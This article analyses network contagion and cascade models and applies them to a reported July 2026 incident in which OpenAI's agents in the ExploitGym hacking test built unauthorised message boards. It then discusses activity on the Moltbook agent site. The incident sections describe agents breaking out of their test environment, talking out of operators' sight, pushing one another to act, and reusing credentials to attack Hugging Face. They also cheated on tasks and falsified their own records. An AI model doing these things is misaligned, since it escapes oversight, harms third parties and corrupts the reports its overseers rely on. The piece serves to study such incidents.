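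The point at which large-scale connection begins can also stay the same when the links change. In *Feedback percolation on complex networks*, Jang, Bianconi and Min (2026) let the share of active links depend on the size of the giant component. With an average of four links per node, the giant component still appeared once a quarter of the links were active, provided that the feedback had no effect until a giant component existed.

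The outcomes above that point were very different. With strong positive feedback, their equation gives a jump from no giant component to one containing about 98 percent of the nodes. With negative feedback, the giant component could keep switching between two sizes. An operator might therefore predict correctly when trouble could start and still be badly wrong about its size. Similarly, Leitch and colleagues report that in temporal networks the reproduction number can be a poor predictor of how far an infection eventually spreads.

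Rankings of nodes are less dependable, partly because acting on a ranking can change the network. In *Compounding Vulnerability*, Cachero (2026) simulated Watts's threshold model on networks of 2,000 nodes with large hubs. When every node had a threshold of 0.22, a failure that started at a random node spread to an average of 0.9 percent of the network. After Cachero removed the best-connected tenth of the nodes, it spread to 23 percent. The hubs had been blocking the cascade because a single failed neighbour could not make them fail.

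With a threshold of 0.10, removing the hubs had the opposite effect and cut the average cascade from 90 percent of the network to 43 percent. Whether to disconnect a hub therefore depends on how easily it fails. In another test, Cachero left every link in place and made only the hubs fail easily. The average cascade grew from 0.3 percent of the network to 95 percent. Even a constantly updated map of the links would not have shown the change in the hubs.

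## Agents that made their own links: the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 began sharing an unauthorised message board. Within a week they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

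OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also gave three outside researchers access to the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did. The researchers published their account as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

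### How the network grew

All the agents could reach one service that supplied software packages. In May, during training, an agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, so the service they depended on for their work also became a way to communicate.

An internal team noticed this in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert saw it again and advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

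On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. By 6 July OpenAI had rebuilt the service, erasing the board in the process, and believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The outage drew a much stronger response than the weeks of messages had, probably because it was easier to notice.

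| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Agents begin using a new board, which stays small. |
| 8 July, 23:00 | Another agent posts the first message on what becomes the main board. |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages there. |
| 9 July, 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages. |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them. |
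| 11 July, from 04:40 | An agent finds a way into Hugging Face's systems. The share of agents taking part in the attack climbs from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Most messages on the board are about the attack. |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same time. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI traces the activity to its agents, stops the tests and closes the boards. |

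The agent that started the main board didn't know about the smaller one. Nobody has established why one board grew and the other didn't. On the main board, agents began their messages with letters that put the messages at the top of the listing, which probably made them easier to find.

OpenAI's technical report dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before the first message in the table. The two accounts probably agree, because Wijk and colleagues mention that the agent discovered it could create entries about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. The 16:01 entry was therefore probably a test.

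The number of agents posting rose from one to 53 in three hours, but had reached only 76 after six. If it had kept multiplying at its initial pace, it would have passed 2,800, so the early growth doesn't look like an epidemic. Isolated agents couldn't receive invitations, so they had to come across the board while searching the service. The growth therefore depended on how many agents were searching, and many more joined after OpenAI launched new sets of agents on 10 and 11 July.

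### What the models would have predicted

OpenAI's intended map had no links between agents, so an epidemic model that kept this map fixed would have predicted no spread.

A map of dependencies would have been more useful because it would have shown thousands of agents connected to one service where they could leave entries for others to see. It would have shown where links could form, though nobody could have predicted from it that agents would use the service to communicate.

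A model that linked every pair of agents would instead have greatly overestimated the board's reach, because most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined it.

The outage on 4 July was a kind of overload, but Motter and Lai's model wouldn't have predicted it, because no node had failed first and the agents had created the extra load themselves. Percolation doesn't describe the attack either, since the agents that took part were all still working.

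The threshold model fits better. Participation rose from about a fifth of the active agents to nearly all of them within hours, as it would in a threshold cascade, and one agent's reasoning included the words "task impossible, peers doing it". But participation would have risen just as quickly if each agent had read that there was a way in and independently decided to use it.

Researchers could use the transcripts to help separate these explanations. They could compare agents that had read the same post about the way in, and check whether those that had seen more attackers were more likely to join. Wijk and colleagues don't report this test.

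An epidemic model would also need to count leftover files as sources of infection. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

### What the agents had in common

The tasks pushed many agents towards cheating. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

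The agents were also very similar. About 95 percent of those involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become much more common as training went on.

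Erasing the board on 6 July removed the messages but not what the model had learned, which helps explain how agents came up with two new boards on the same day. The copies' shared training, which had rewarded improvised communication, is also a more specific common cause than the general tendency of language models to make similar errors.

Agents sometimes invented the same thing separately. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox, apparently without knowing of the first. About eight hours after that, an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox and explicitly copied the idea. Wijk and colleagues could tell copying from reinvention here because the transcripts record what each agent had read and how it reasoned.

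### What spread by message

The credentials clearly spread by message, since one agent found them and others used them after reading its post. Methods spread the same way. Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

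Messages from other agents could also change an agent's decision. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the plan when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Some agents read the board and refused to take part in the attack.

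The attack also stemmed from a false belief that the scoring program would check how agents had obtained their answers. Many agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks by cheating, so they went looking for information about the program. OpenAI's version did not make this check, and the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier.

This belief had a common source and could also spread by contagion. Some agents got it from the published paper on ExploitGym, which does describe such a check, and then repeated it on the board. Agents with different sources might have doubted it, but no agent could see the real scoring program.

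The investigators used an AI model to list the reasons given by each of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

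The table is only tentative evidence that most agents joined for their own purposes. The most common reason depends on the false belief, which some agents may have picked up from the board. The investigators also had no time to check the model's classifications in detail.

Probably, shared causes gave the agents a reason to cheat, and messages gave most of them the means to attack Hugging Face. In May, when the first board was a day old, an agent in training had already turned to Hugging Face for a missing file and used an exposed credential to search for it. An agent could therefore think of looking there without being part of a large group, but hundreds of agents probably would not have found a way in separately.

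### What the investigators could not establish

These records are far better than those in most studies of contagion. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and found the likely author of another six. They estimate that the records cover a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

But nearly all the transcripts come from agents that had some contact with the board. To measure the board's effect, researchers would need to compare these agents with others that had the same tasks but never found it. They could also rerun the same agents without the board, but OpenAI had restricted access to the internal model after the incident, and the investigators couldn't use it.

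In a related test that OpenAI ran afterwards, its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. This suggests that the conditions all the agents shared mattered a lot, but it doesn't show how much the board added.

The investigators could not read everything by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified actions in at least 7 percent of the transcripts, although those the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

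### Were there hubs?

One agent did much of the early organising. It had the same task as the agent that started the main board, took over that agent's notes on 9 July and sent out hundreds of assignments, parts of which other agents often passed on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from this organising agent, directly or indirectly. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent.

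That agent sent about 20 percent of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5 percent by 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack. An operator who had ranked the agents on the first day and watched only the top one would have missed the main organisers of the attack.

The coordinators were also replaceable. The investigators identified the eleven most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them had stopped by early on 12 July. Activity fell sharply, but many other agents had stopped too, so losing the coordinators may have had little to do with it. OpenAI's timeline shows agents still reaching new parts of Hugging Face's systems that night and copying its source code early on 13 July. By then, another agent had become an important coordinator.

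A single post could matter as much as any agent. At least three agents seem to have found a way to falsify their own records before a fourth did, but their methods didn't spread. The fourth posted a package that others could easily use, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had falsified records. The times are partly reconstructed, so the order may be wrong. If the order is right, how easy a post was to use mattered more here than who had the idea first.

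### Would closing the board have been enough?

OpenAI had in effect already tried this once. Agents had a new main board about 26 hours after the first recorded runs of the resumed test began, and they had a smaller board several hours before the main one.

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI estimates the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the package service. Closing this hub might not have stopped the messages, because agents had also left messages elsewhere in the service and shared files through outside websites. Those channels carried little traffic while the main board was open, but agents could have moved to them if it had closed. Standard percolation models leave out this kind of rerouting.

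Closing the board could still have delayed the agents. About 54 hours passed between the first message on the main board and the discovery of a way into Hugging Face. A 26-hour delay would have been substantial, especially for agents with limited budgets. But agents that already knew how useful a board was might have replaced it faster.

On 20 July, responders disabled 311 parts of the service that agents had used for messages. They also blocked the test and cut back network access, so we can't tell how much disabling those parts achieved on its own. Removing the impossible tasks would instead have dealt with one of the common causes. OpenAI now also rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

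### Moltbook, a site built for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, shows what can happen when agents have a place to talk but no shared task. It looked very large at first, with over 150,000 agents registered within three days. By then, some had apparently founded a religion.

Most agents on Moltbook didn't hold conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that 6.5 percent of comments received a reply. When one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first about 20 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 70 percent in some human networks. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) puts this figure at about 1 percent, but it counted each comment as a reply to the post's author and treats its result as a lower bound.

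On the July board, by contrast, more than a third of the messages were replies that named a sender or recipient. The two measures aren't the same, but the gap between the results is large. The July agents had similar problems and could use one another's discoveries. Most Moltbook agents woke every few hours, looked at the latest posts and had little reason to return to a conversation. A transmission rate measured on Moltbook would probably have been far too low for the July board.

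Attention and replies on Moltbook were unevenly distributed. The top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). The typical agent had replied to only one other, while a few had replied to a great many.

A false claim could spread widely from a hub that gets many replies, because many agents read its posts. A hub that replies to many others is more likely to pick up a false claim, because it has read many posts, but it may have few readers of its own. Removing the agents that reply most could therefore do little to stop the claim from spreading.

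People also controlled much of the activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 per account. If one owner gives 88 agents the same instruction, they may all post the same thing without having read one another's posts. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in Li's data, often within a second of one another.

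Li tried to separate human influence from independent activity by looking at the timing of each agent's posts. An agent on its own schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person's prompts should make those intervals irregular. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 percent posted regularly enough to seem independent, 55 percent were irregular enough to suggest human influence, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six widely reported phenomena, including the religion, and found that none began with a clearly independent agent.

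These percentages are uncertain, because timing can be irregular for reasons other than human influence. For example, the site shut down for 44 hours during the study. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after, would score about 1.5 on Li's measure of irregularity if the shutdown counted as one of its intervals. That is well above the cutoff of 1.0 for human influence.

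Heavy posting doesn't rule out human direction either. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. The posting must have been largely automated, but a person could still have chosen the topics. A map of Moltbook that includes only the agents would leave out the people who gave many of them their instructions.
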